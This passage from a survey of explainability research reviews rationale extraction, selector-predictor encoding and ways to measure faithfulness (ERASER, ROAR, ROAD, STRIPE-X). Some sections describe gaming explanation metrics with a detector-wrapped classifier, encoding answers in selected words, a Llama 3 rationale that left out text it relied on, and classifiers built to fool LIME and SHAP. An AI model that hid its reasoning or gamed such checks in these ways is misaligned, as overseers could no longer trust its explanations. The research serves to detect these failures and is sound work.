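On all three artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the deciding number in 100% of cases, while L2X did so in at most 61.5%. But irrelevant features made up a larger share of REAL-X's selections than of INVASE's (10.7%, 6.3% and 2.6% on the three datasets, compared with 1.3%, 3.1% and 1.1%).

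For each of 50 chest X-rays, two radiologists also ranked the selections of four methods by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is the best. The jointly trained BASE-X came next with 2.29, and L2X was last with 3.57. These ranks measure plausibility, but REAL-X also did best under EVAL-X, which did not depend on human opinion.

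The predictor in REAL-X has a hard task because it must work with any subset of the features. Ellinson and colleagues point out that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. If the predictor handles some subsets badly, the selector may leave out relevant features or add irrelevant ones.

Random subsets also do not stop a selector from working out the answer and then choosing real words that happen to suggest it. In the review that mentions Iran, the selector could still base its answer on the country and pass on "disappointed", which the predictor would treat as evidence. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates a similar problem with EVAL-X. The researchers took the label a model had already predicted for a film review and picked words strongly associated with that label. With only ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7%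 accuracy, too high for it to detect the encoding. REAL-X's predictor trains the same way, so it would probably accept such selections too.

### Hiding features behind random values

Hide&Seek, the 2026 method of Ellinson and colleagues, goes back to training the selector and predictor together but disguises which features are missing by replacing each hidden feature with a value drawn at random from the data instead of a zero. In the ice-cream seller example, a temperature hidden on a warm day might appear as 8 °C. The predictor cannot distinguish this value from a real one, so it wrongly predicts no sales. The selector therefore has to reveal the temperature.

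The method also hides features by degrees. The predictor receives

m × real value + (1 − m) × random value,

where the selector sets m between 0 and 1 for each feature. With a real temperature of 30 °C, a random value of 10 °C and m = 0.9, it receives 28 °C. Because this mixture changes smoothly with m, ordinary gradients can train both networks. The penalty on m starts near zero and grows during training, so the model learns to predict well before it has to select few features.

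Ellinson and colleagues show that a code is impossible if the selector reveals each feature completely or not at all and the replacements are realistic given the revealed features. Hide&Seek meets neither condition exactly. It draws each replacement separately, which can produce odd combinations, such as a hot day with snow. A predictor that learned which combinations are realistic could sometimes recognise a replacement.

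In tests, this does not seem to have led to a code. Hide&Seek selected the deciding feature in more than 99.4% of cases on average, even when the correlation between every pair of features was 0.9. The researchers also tested it on real credit-card data, using artificial labels that made the client's age determine which other features mattered. Hide&Seek found between 87% and 96% of the relevant features, compared with 48% to 79% for REAL-X, but 28% to 39% of Hide&Seek's selections were irrelevant. On a simpler version of the task, without a deciding feature, it found 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE found all of them.

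Partial hiding also weakens the guarantee that unselected features do not contribute to the prediction. A feature counts as selected if m is above 0.5, so one with m = 0.4 is left out of the explanation even though 40% of its value reaches the predictor. The experiments covered tables and images but not text.

### Separate training

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

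1. An ordinary classifier trains on the full texts.
2. A program scores the words using that classifier's attention weights or gradients, then keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage.
3. A new classifier trains only on the words that the program kept, and makes the final predictions.

The second stage can optionally train a separate network to make the selections. With or without it, the selection step gets no feedback from the final classifier, so the two cannot learn a shared code.

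The table shows the final classifier's F1 score for predicting labels, averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect. The researchers tried several versions of FRESH and two of the 2016 design, and the table gives the best result for each design.

| Task | Words kept | Full text | FRESH | 2016 design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
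| Medical evidence | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Full film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH was also more consistent across random seeds. On film review sentences, its scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82, while those of the 2016 design ranged from 0.47 to 0.84. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the 2016 design. It tended to select either every word or none, so Jain and colleagues forced it to keep a fixed number of words when they tested it.

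Jain and colleagues call their rationales faithful only with respect to the final classifier, which receives no other text. The first classifier's attention weights may be a poor guide to its reasoning, but the researchers say this does not matter because the first classifier does not make the final prediction. It still influences which words the final classifier receives, however. If "Iran" causes it to give "disappointed" a high score, the final classifier will use "disappointed" and the rationale will not show the influence of "Iran". The researchers acknowledge that they cannot readily tell why their method selected a rationale, and that they do not clearly understand how the final classifier uses it.

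The separation stops the final classifier from influencing which words are selected, but the classifier still trains on those words and can learn any accidental pattern in them. If the scores happened to favour full stops in positive reviews, the classifier could learn to treat a full stop as praise, though the selection would not then adapt to strengthen the pattern. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's finding that the positions of the selected words revealed something about FRESH's decisions, though usually less than for the 2016 design.

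*Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) describes FOCI, a method that selects small tiles from images of tissue slides to explain a classifier's predictions. The classifier is already trained and stays fixed while a selector learns which tiles support its predictions. The classifier therefore cannot adapt to the selector or learn a code, and the tiles explain the model that people use. But FOCI is a post-hoc method, and its selector could still exploit the way the classifier responds to incomplete slides.

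### Training against an attacker

Liu and colleagues also use their attacker, which is trained to select words that reverse the predictor's verdict, to train the predictor. They alternate between training the attacker and training the selector and predictor. The selector and predictor learn as usual, but the predictor also learns to give each verdict a probability of 50% when it receives the attacker's words. For example, if the predictor has learned to treat full stops as praise, the attacker will select full stops from bad reviews, and the predictor will learn that they are neutral.

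A bad review may also contain real praise, which the attacker could select. The predictor would then learn to treat some real evidence as neutral. Liu and colleagues calculate that its confidence in the correct meaning would settle at

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂),

where P₁ is the share of good reviews that contain the praise and P₂ is the share of bad ones. If these are 80% and 20%, the confidence is 90%. The researchers assume that praise is at least as common in good reviews as in bad ones, which keeps the confidence at 75% or more.

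This calculation also shows a limit of the method, which is that the attacker makes the code less useful but not worthless. A full stop appears in almost every review, so P₁ and P₂ are about equal. If the selector chose full stops only from good reviews, the predictor would still treat a full stop as a sign of a good review with 75% confidence. Real evidence is more useful than that, which may be enough to lead the selector to choose it. The fall in successful attacks to about 50% suggests that it often is.

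With about 10% of the words selected, adding the attacker raised the F1 overlap with human highlights for beer appearance from 48.8 to 57.8. The gains were smaller for aroma (63.7 to 66.6) and palate (58.7 to 62.0). Accuracy also improved on all three, for example from 79.7% to 82.8% for appearance.

However, the text experiments used a single random seed. *Breaking Free from MMI*, a 2025 paper with several of the same researchers, repeated some of them with five seeds and about 15% of the words selected:

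| Dataset | Original gain in F1, one seed | Later gain in F1, five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 to 57.8 | 66.5 to 67.1 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 to 66.6 | 65.8 to 67.6 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 to 47.1 | 46.8 to 47.1 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 to 36.4 | 35.6 to 36.5 |

All the later gains are smaller than or close to the variation between seeds. The longer rationales may explain part of the difference, but the large original gains are weak evidence that the attacker helps in general.

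### A different goal for the selector

*Breaking Free from MMI* also proposes N2R, a method that stops rewarding the selector for correct predictions. That reward barely increases when the selector completes a partial rationale. If a review contains "The food is very delicious" and "I like it very much", either phrase is enough to predict a good rating, so adding the other barely helps. The researchers confirmed this by replacing parts of human highlights with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the words were real evidence, adding more improved the predictions only slowly.

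N2R instead rewards the selector when the predictor's internal vector for the rationale is long. The reasoning is that networks tend to produce longer vectors for inputs with features they have learned to use than for unfamiliar inputs. In the tests with five seeds, N2R reached an F1 overlap of 72.7 for beer appearance and 68.7 for aroma, better than the attacker on both. Combining the new reward with the old one raised the scores to 75.2 and 71.3.

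These results show better agreement with human highlights, but they do not rule out a code. The predictor still trains on the selector's choices. If it learned to rely on full stops, the full stops could also produce a long vector, and N2R would reward the selector for choosing them.

Dai and Goebel's imitation training has a similar limitation, because the small model could also copy a code from the larger one. Zheng and colleagues had described this possibility, in which a selector learns to imitate both a hidden classifier and the word choices based on that classifier's decisions.

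### Accuracy and training effort

A third network adds computation, but tuning can be the greater burden. Jain and colleagues found that the 2016 design needed an extensive search for suitable length and switch penalties, which they had to repeat for each new rationale length. FRESH trains separate models but needs no such search. Adding Yu and colleagues' opponent network keeps the noisy REINFORCE training and introduces a margin and another penalty weight to choose, while N2R needs no extra network.

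Ellinson and colleagues timed four methods on 10,000 artificial training examples. L2X took 3 seconds, Hide&Seek 5 seconds, REAL-X 76 seconds and INVASE 79 minutes. L2X, the fastest method, is prone to encoding, but Hide&Seek took only two seconds longer.

The label-aware selector with an opponent was 1.4 percentage points less accurate on beer reviews than a model given the full input, and REAL-X was 4.0 points less accurate on digits. FRESH's F1 scores were 0.01 to 0.09 lower. Comparing a repaired model with one that uses a code can make the repair look worse than it is. L2X was 2.2 points more accurate than REAL-X on digits, but nearly all of its accuracy came from the position of a single pixel.

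## How is faithfulness measured, and can the measures be trusted?

Opponents, attackers and separate training are all meant to make rationales more faithful, so comparing them requires measuring faithfulness. The usual method is to delete words according to the explanation and measure how the prediction changes. These scores are easy to compute and need no human judges. But an explanation can also score well because its choice of words encodes the answer, or because the model reacts oddly to incomplete text.

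### Two deletion scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence for each label, and proposed two scores that much later work uses. Let P be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

comprehensiveness = P(full text) − P(text without the rationale)

sufficiency = P(full text) − P(rationale alone)

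Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.30 for the review without the rationale, and 0.85 for the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.60, which suggests that the rationale contained most of the evidence. The sufficiency score is 0.05. Lower is better, so "sufficiency gap" is a clearer name. Some later papers reverse the sign of this score.

Many explanations score every word instead of selecting some, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues use five cut-offs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and average the results. They also evaluate random rankings for comparison, because the results depend heavily on the model. The table shows their results for one classifier of film reviews. The last column shows how highly each method ranks the words that people highlighted, with a maximum of 1.

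| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both deletion scores, although its agreement with people was barely better than chance. Attention had the highest agreement with people but the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods.

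### Agreement with human highlights

The last column measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Yet many papers on rationale extraction, including most that report gains on the beer and hotel reviews, rank their methods mainly by overlap with human highlights.

ERASER encouraged this practice. DeYoung and colleagues regard models with a separate selector as inherently faithful, because the predictor receives only the rationale, so they score these models only by how well their rationales agree with human ones. One of their results shows how little this agreement can reveal about faithfulness. On a fact-checking dataset, they trained the 2016 design once with human highlights and once without. The first version's rationales had an F1 overlap of 0.234 with the human ones and the second version's had an overlap of zero, yet the two versions predicted the labels about equally well, with F1 scores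 of 0.719 and 0.718. The difference in overlap is not evidence about faithfulness if both versions are faithful by design, and ERASER has no score that would show it if they are not.

Human highlights are also an uncertain standard. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators' highlights had an average F1 overlap of only 0.617 with the majority's. In several of the original datasets, annotators stopped once they had marked enough evidence to justify the label, so a model could lose points for selecting good evidence they had not marked. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete highlights for some of the test texts.

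Image researchers do something similar. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) cites overlap with the outline of the predicted object as part of its evidence for "improved faithfulness". But if a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, an accurate explanation would highlight the water and score badly, like a rationale that contains the hospital's name.

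### Scoring a model that selects its own words

We learn little from the sufficiency gap when a model has a selector and a predictor. The predictor sees only the rationale even when the model is given the full review, so giving it the rationale again repeats the same calculation, and the gap is zero whatever the rationale contains. L2X, which conveyed a digit through the position of one pixel, would get a perfect score. If we instead run the whole model on the rationale, the selector may choose fewer words than before, and the gap then depends on how the selector handles a fragment of a review.

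Comprehensiveness is more informative but ambiguous. Under the first-word, last-word code, deleting "colour" from "Pours with lovely amber colour" makes the selector pick "amber", which is now the last word, so the prediction stays the same. Comprehensiveness is therefore about zero, as it should be. But a model that doesn't use such a code would also score near zero if the reviewer praised the colour twice, because its selector could pick the other phrase.

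Both scores are also less reliable for any model because texts with words removed are unlike the texts it was trained on. When the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the model may have lost its evidence, or it may be reacting to broken sentences. The sufficiency gap can even be negative. On reports of medical trials, a weak classifier in ERASER had a gap of −0.138, meaning that it became more confident when it received only the words with the largest gradients.

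An experiment with photographs shows how large this effect can be. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image with a constant colour. A network trained on normal images classified 76.68% of normal images correctly, but only 0.5% of the altered ones. A new network trained on altered images classified 63.53% of them correctly. The altered images still contained most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

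### Retraining on the altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues therefore built retraining into their measure, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. An explanation method scores every pixel of every training and test image.
2. A program replaces the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. A new network trains from scratch on the altered training images.
4. The researchers measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

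A large fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method, because it means the remaining pixels could not replace the ones it identified. Hooker and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

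On three large collections of photographs, several popular gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine the results from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

Retraining has its own problems, because the new network is not the one that the explanation describes and may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues warn about this for models that ignore some inputs by design, and recommend blanking those inputs before retraining. This doesn't work for a rationale model, because its predictor ignores everything outside the rationale. Blanking those words and then removing the rationale would leave nothing to train on.

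### How retraining can learn a code

In their paper on encoding, Jethani and colleagues object that a retrained network can learn the selector's code. A new classifier trained on first-word, last-word rationales would always be right, so the rationales would seem perfectly sufficient. *Don't be fooled* (2023) repeats this objection and adds that retraining takes a lot of computation, because each type of explanation needs its own network.

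The same leak can make a good explanation look bad. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible explanation highlights the object. ROAR blanks those pixels, but a new network trained on the altered images can use the position of the blank area to classify them. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the explanation gets a poor score.

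Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information with an identity. Let C be the class, M the pattern of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, and let I stand for mutual information:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is all the information the altered image contains about the class. This information largely determines the new network's accuracy. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once we know the pattern, and the test should measure this term. The second term is the information about the class in the pattern itself, and the third is the part of that information that can't be recovered from the altered image.

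If the object is equally likely to be on either side, the pattern contains one bit of information about the class. The remaining pixels add nothing, and the blank area fully reveals the pattern, so the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1 − 0, and the whole result comes from the shape of the blank area.

The ROAD ("remove and debias") method fills the removed pixels with noisy estimates, which makes it hard for a network to detect which pixels are missing. With this change, retraining made little difference to the results, and skipping it cut computation by up to 99%. Rankings also became more consistent between tests that remove the most important pixels first and tests that remove the least important first. ROAD is still in use, for example in *Spectral Integrated Gradients*.

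However, Song, Cha and Seo found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) that blurring an explanation tends to improve its score. They blurred the importance maps from several methods without using the image or the model. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, guarantees that this cannot add information about the model. Yet the blurred maps got better average scores in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

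The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid blocks, which destroys more of an image than removing scattered pixels. Song and colleagues tested this by randomly removing half of each image in a set of bird photographs. A retrained network still got 71% right when the missing half was scattered pixels, but 28% when it was a single rectangle. Neither kind of removal depended on a model, so the shape of the removed area alone can produce a good ROAR score.

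### Better scores without better explanations

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* demonstrates this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The researchers trained a detector to recognise whether a text was a complete review, a rationale alone, or a review with its rationale removed. They then put the detector in front of an ordinary classifier:

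- For a complete review, the classifier answers as usual.
- For a rationale alone, the program gives the predicted label a probability of 1.
- For a review without its rationale, it gives that label a probability of 0.

In the earlier example, the rationale would stay the same, but comprehensiveness would rise from 0.60 to 0.90 and the sufficiency gap would fall from 0.05 to −0.10, which is better than the supposedly perfect score of 0. The next table shows the effect on comprehensiveness for film reviews, where each explanation consisted of the top 10% of the words.

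| Explanation | Ordinary classifier | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The F1 score for predicting the labels stayed at 92.4. Random words scored far higher with the detector than LIME did without it. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the ordinary classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the explanation.

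Nobody would build such a program in good faith, but it shows that two models can agree on almost every complete review and still get very different scores, because the scores depend on how a model handles texts it never receives in normal use. This is a serious problem for comparing models. It matters less for comparing explanation methods on one fixed model, as in the ERASER table, although the way that model handles broken text could still favour one method.

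The researchers also varied the number of words selected in their attack on EVAL-X. The attack selects words typical of the label a classifier has already predicted. The classifier was right 92.5% of the time, and the researchers counted a code as detected if EVAL-X scored more than 10% below that.

| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of EVAL-X | 61.5% | 77.6% | 83.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% |

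The ten-word selections only narrowly escaped detection, and their result varied by about five points between training runs. With direct access to EVAL-X, the researchers needed only one word, which they could find by searching the review for any word that made EVAL-X give the desired label.

The words in the table do help predict the label. "Terrible" is evidence that a review is negative, and EVAL-X correctly identifies it as predictive. But the procedure used nothing from the classifier except its answer, so the words can't show how the classifier reached that answer.

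### Which scores detect encoding?

Puli and colleagues say that an explanation encodes when the choice of inputs adds information about the label beyond the values of those inputs. They use this definition to set two standards for a score. A *weak detector* is a score that never gives its best possible value to an explanation that encodes. A *strong detector* ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

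Their test case has the same structure as the troponin example but uses three fair coins. The third coin determines which of the other two matters, and the label matches the selected coin 90% of the time. The table gives the scores that follow from these probabilities.

| Selected coins | Encodes? | Accuracy under ROAR (lower is better) | EVAL-X (higher is better) | STRIPE-X (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
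| The third coin and the one that matters | No | 50% | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that matters | Yes | 50% | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the third coin | No | 70% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

ROAR gives the encoding explanation the best possible result, since nobody can predict the label once the relevant coin is gone. It is therefore not even a weak detector. Puli and colleagues reach the same verdict on a test that they attribute to FRESH, which deletes the selected features entirely and predicts from the rest. (The final classifier in FRESH itself trains on the words that the program keeps.)

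EVAL-X, measured here by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label, is a weak detector. It ranks the complete explanation first but places the encoding explanation above the third coin alone. This matters when explanations must be short, because an encoding explanation gets the best EVAL-X score if only one coin is allowed.

STRIPE-X, their own score, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

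STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (average mutual information between the label and whether the explanation selects those positions, given the values there).

The mutual information is zero if the explanation doesn't encode. For the encoding explanation in the table, it is about 0.10. Puli and colleagues set α to 20 in their experiments, which makes the penalty about 2.04. They prove that STRIPE-X is a strong detector if α is large enough. With two equally likely labels, guessing scores −0.69, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

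The scores were tested on images made of four patches, where a colour determined which of two animal pictures decided the label. REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random subsets to prevent encoding, was allowed to select only one patch. In every image it selected the relevant animal and omitted the colour, and STRIPE-X flagged this. In earlier tests by Jethani and colleagues, REAL-X could select several features and always included the one that determined which others mattered, so the one-patch limit probably caused the failure.

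In another test, the language model Llama 3 was prompted to classify short reviews and select every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, then ended with either a confirmation of the adjectives or an instruction to swap them. In more than 70% of cases, Llama selected the correct adjective but left out the final sentence. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

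STRIPE-X uses trained networks to estimate the probabilities, and Puli and colleagues acknowledge that bad estimates can penalise a non-encoding explanation or let an encoding one pass. The standard is also debatable. In the coin example, a strong detector must prefer the explanation that always selects the third coin, which on its own is uninformative about the label, to one that identifies the coin that matters.

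An explanation can also be free of encoding without being faithful. One that always selects the first three words of a review can't encode anything, but the model may not use those words. Puli and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse explaining data with explaining a model. They say researchers should test an explanation of a model by scoring it against the model's own outputs, not the true labels.

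### Self-explaining graph networks

In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) applied deletion tests to models that are supposed to be faithful by design. Graph neural networks (GNNs) process items joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Self-explaining GNNs also output part of the graph as the explanation for their prediction. Of the four models tested, GISST scores the links and features, while ProtGNN and two versions of PIGNN compare the graph with prototypes learned from training examples.

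The researchers measured whether the selected part was enough for the prediction, whether the prediction changed without it, and how much the probabilities shifted when the model received only that part. They call the last measure *unfaithfulness*, and 0 is the best score. They then repeated every test with random parts of the same size. The table shows some of the unfaithfulness scores, averaged over five runs.

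| Model and task | Accuracy | Model's explanation | Random part |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, entry of molecules into the brain | 86% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GISST, entry of molecules into the brain | 87% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ProtGNN, molecules that cause mutations | 82% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PIGNN+T, artificial shapes | 98% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| PIGNN+P, artificial shapes | 100% | 0.50 | 0.42 |

ProtGNN's perfect score is uninformative because a random part of the molecule did equally well. In the last row's task, a house shape or a ring of five points fully determines the label. PIGNN+P classified every graph correctly, yet its predictions changed more when it received its own explanation than when it received a random part. The same model had the best score in the table's first task, so a good result on one dataset does not guarantee a good result on another.

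Christiansen and colleagues suggest that the explanations may be faithful to the prototypes, and that the error arises in translating prototypes back into atoms and bonds. But a graph fragment is also an out-of-distribution input, so the test itself may cause part of the error. Christiansen and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and GISST's score of 0.22 had a standard deviation of 0.15. Comparing the explanations with random parts is still useful because it reveals scores that look good only because the test is easy.

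### Tests with known answers

Researchers can also check an explanation by arranging in advance what the model has to use. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tests rationale models on reviews in which articles, such as "the", indicate the label. A rationale without any articles must then be misleading. Precision and recall for the articles are better evidence here than overlap with human highlights, because the researchers know which words indicate the label.

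The models selected between 7% and 15% of the words, and all of them predicted the label with more than 97% accuracy. All but one selected the articles almost perfectly. The exception tended to pick the first few words of every review, along with some articles, a fault that its accuracy did not reveal.

Success in such a test may not carry over to ordinary reviews, where the evidence is less obvious and spread over many words. More complicated tasks can reveal further errors, as Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues showed for Shapley values in 2025 using logical formulas. Even then, they knew what the networks computed but not the internal steps, so they could check only which inputs mattered.

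Known answers could also help when measures disagree, as they did in the 2026 study by Shanklin and colleagues. But researchers running such a test would first have to decide what the explanation claims. A measure of whether the selected words are enough and a measure of whether they are necessary can give opposite results for the same explanation, and both can be right.

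## Are built-in explanations better than those added afterwards?

A deletion test can compare two explanations of the same model. But a developer choosing between LIME and a rationale extractor is usually also choosing between two models, because LIME explains an existing classifier and the extractor has to replace it. The choice therefore also depends on accuracy, cost and access to the model.

### How the main post-hoc methods work

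Suppose a classifier gives the short review "Tastes pleasantly bitter" a 90% chance of being positive. To calculate a weight for each word, LIME runs the classifier on copies of the review with words missing, and gives copies closer to the original a higher proximity weight. In this small example, only the last two words can be removed, and all the numbers are made up.

| Copy | Probability of "positive" | Proximity weight |
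|---|---|---|
| Tastes pleasantly bitter | 0.90 | 1 |
| Tastes pleasantly | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| Tastes bitter | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Tastes | 0.50 | 0.1 |

LIME then looks for the sum with the smallest squared errors, after multiplying each error by the copy's proximity weight. The result is

fitted probability = 0.30 + 0.54 × (pleasantly) + 0.04 × (bitter),

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing. The sum gives 0.88 for the full review, close to the true 0.90. It gives 0.30 for "Tastes" alone, where the classifier gave 0.50, but that copy hardly counts. If all four copies counted equally, the two word weights would be 0.45 and −0.05, and "bitter" would appear to count against the review.

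Longer texts need far more copies. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and the explanation took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that the fitting process adds.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Starting from "Tastes", adding "pleasantly" raises the probability by 0.30, and then adding "bitter" raises it by another 0.10. In the other order, "bitter" lowers the probability by 0.20, and "pleasantly" then raises it by 0.60. The averages are 0.45 for "pleasantly" and −0.05 for "bitter".

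These scores add up to 0.40, the difference between 0.90 and the starting value of 0.50. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of assigning additive scores has this property and two others: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three. In the example, LIME and SHAP give "bitter" scores with different signs, although both scores are calculated correctly. The word lowers the probability on its own but raises it after "pleasantly", and the two methods average these effects differently.

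Calculating SHAP values exactly requires running the model on every subset of features, which for 20 words means more than a million subsets. SHAP therefore usually uses a sample of these subsets. It fills in the missing features, typically with values from other examples, and common versions assume that the features are independent.

A gradient takes about as long to compute as running the network once or twice, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a score rises by 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. The gradient at 2 is zero, even though the feature produced the whole rise. *Integrated Gradients* averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the average is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the feature gets the correct total of 1. SmoothGrad averages gradients over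 noisy copies of the input, Guided BackProp discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and GradCAM measures gradients at a late layer to find broad regions of an image.

Using attention weights as an explanation takes no extra calculation, because the network already uses them in a weighted sum of the vectors for the positions in the text. Designers usually add attention to improve accuracy, not to explain the output.

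### Five points of comparison

| Method | What it explains | Access needed | Cost per explanation | What is guaranteed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The model's responses near one input | Inputs and outputs | Often thousands of runs | The best weighted sum for the copies tried | The weights depend on the choice of copies |
| SHAP | The gap between this output and an average one | Inputs and outputs | Many runs, and exponentially many for an exact answer | The scores add up to the gap | People read a score as the effect of changing the feature |
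| Gradients | The effect of tiny changes | The network's internals | One or a few passes, more for averaged versions | The plain gradient is exact for tiny enough changes | A feature that matters can have a gradient of zero |
| Attention | How the network combined its internal vectors | The network's internals | None | The weights multiplied those vectors | A word's vector also contains information about other words |
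| Rationale extractor | Which words reached the predictor | A new model | None after training | The predictor received no other words | The selection encodes the answer |
| Concept model | How concept scores produced the output | A new model, and often concept labels | None after training | The contributions add up to the output | A score contains more than its name suggests |

SOCRAT belongs with LIME in this comparison, although it explains a whole output text.

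The second column also shows why two explanations can differ without either being wrong. Camburu found that two common classes of explanation method look for different things, a difference that usually goes unstated. When either of two words is enough to produce a prediction, Shapley values divide the credit equally between them, while a method that looks for the smallest sufficient set of words returns only one.

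### The case for building explanations in

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes and build models that people can understand directly. Her main example is COMPAS, the program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules that is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years in these cases:

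- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

If a model predicts arrest when one of its rules applies and no arrest otherwise, a defendant can check which rule applied and whether the facts are right. Rudin points out that if people make errors in 1% of COMPAS entries, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error. A post-hoc explanation would add a second model that could also be wrong.

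Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, she finds little difference between simple and complex methods. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained more by reading the models and correcting the faults they found in the data.

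Rudin's evidence is strongest for models like the three rules, which a person can read in full. Rationale extractors and concept networks reveal much less. Rudin criticises highlights on images because they show which part a network uses but not how the network uses it. In her example, the highlights for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same picture of a dog are almost identical. Rationales have the same limitation. Rudin acknowledges a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, and her argument is weaker for models closer to the lightly constrained end.

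### Highlights that do not depend on the model

Experiments with *saliency maps*, which show the importance of each pixel in an image, support Rudin's distrust of post-hoc methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained image network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another. This should completely change any explanation of what the network had learned. The gradient and GradCAM maps did change, but the Guided BackProp maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

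With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible through much of the process, but the pattern of positive and negative scores soon bore no relation to the original. The method multiplies gradients by the input, which carries the bird's shape into the map. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed this change in the scores.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95% of these false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had not learned to recognise digits. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using any model.

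*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original test's result depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it. The paper instead uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided BackProp passed this version of the test because it highlighted the relevant object for trained networks and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The original test is still a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible, but it is weaker evidence that Guided BackProp never reflects the model.

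*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the same test to an image classifier designed to produce its own saliency maps. The maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized. This shows that they depend on what the network learned, but not that they describe it correctly.

Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminated by race or gender, yet both methods produced harmless-looking explanations for them. A regulator who can only query a company's model therefore cannot treat such an explanation as proof that the model is fair. This kind of deception is much harder with a model that has three published rules.

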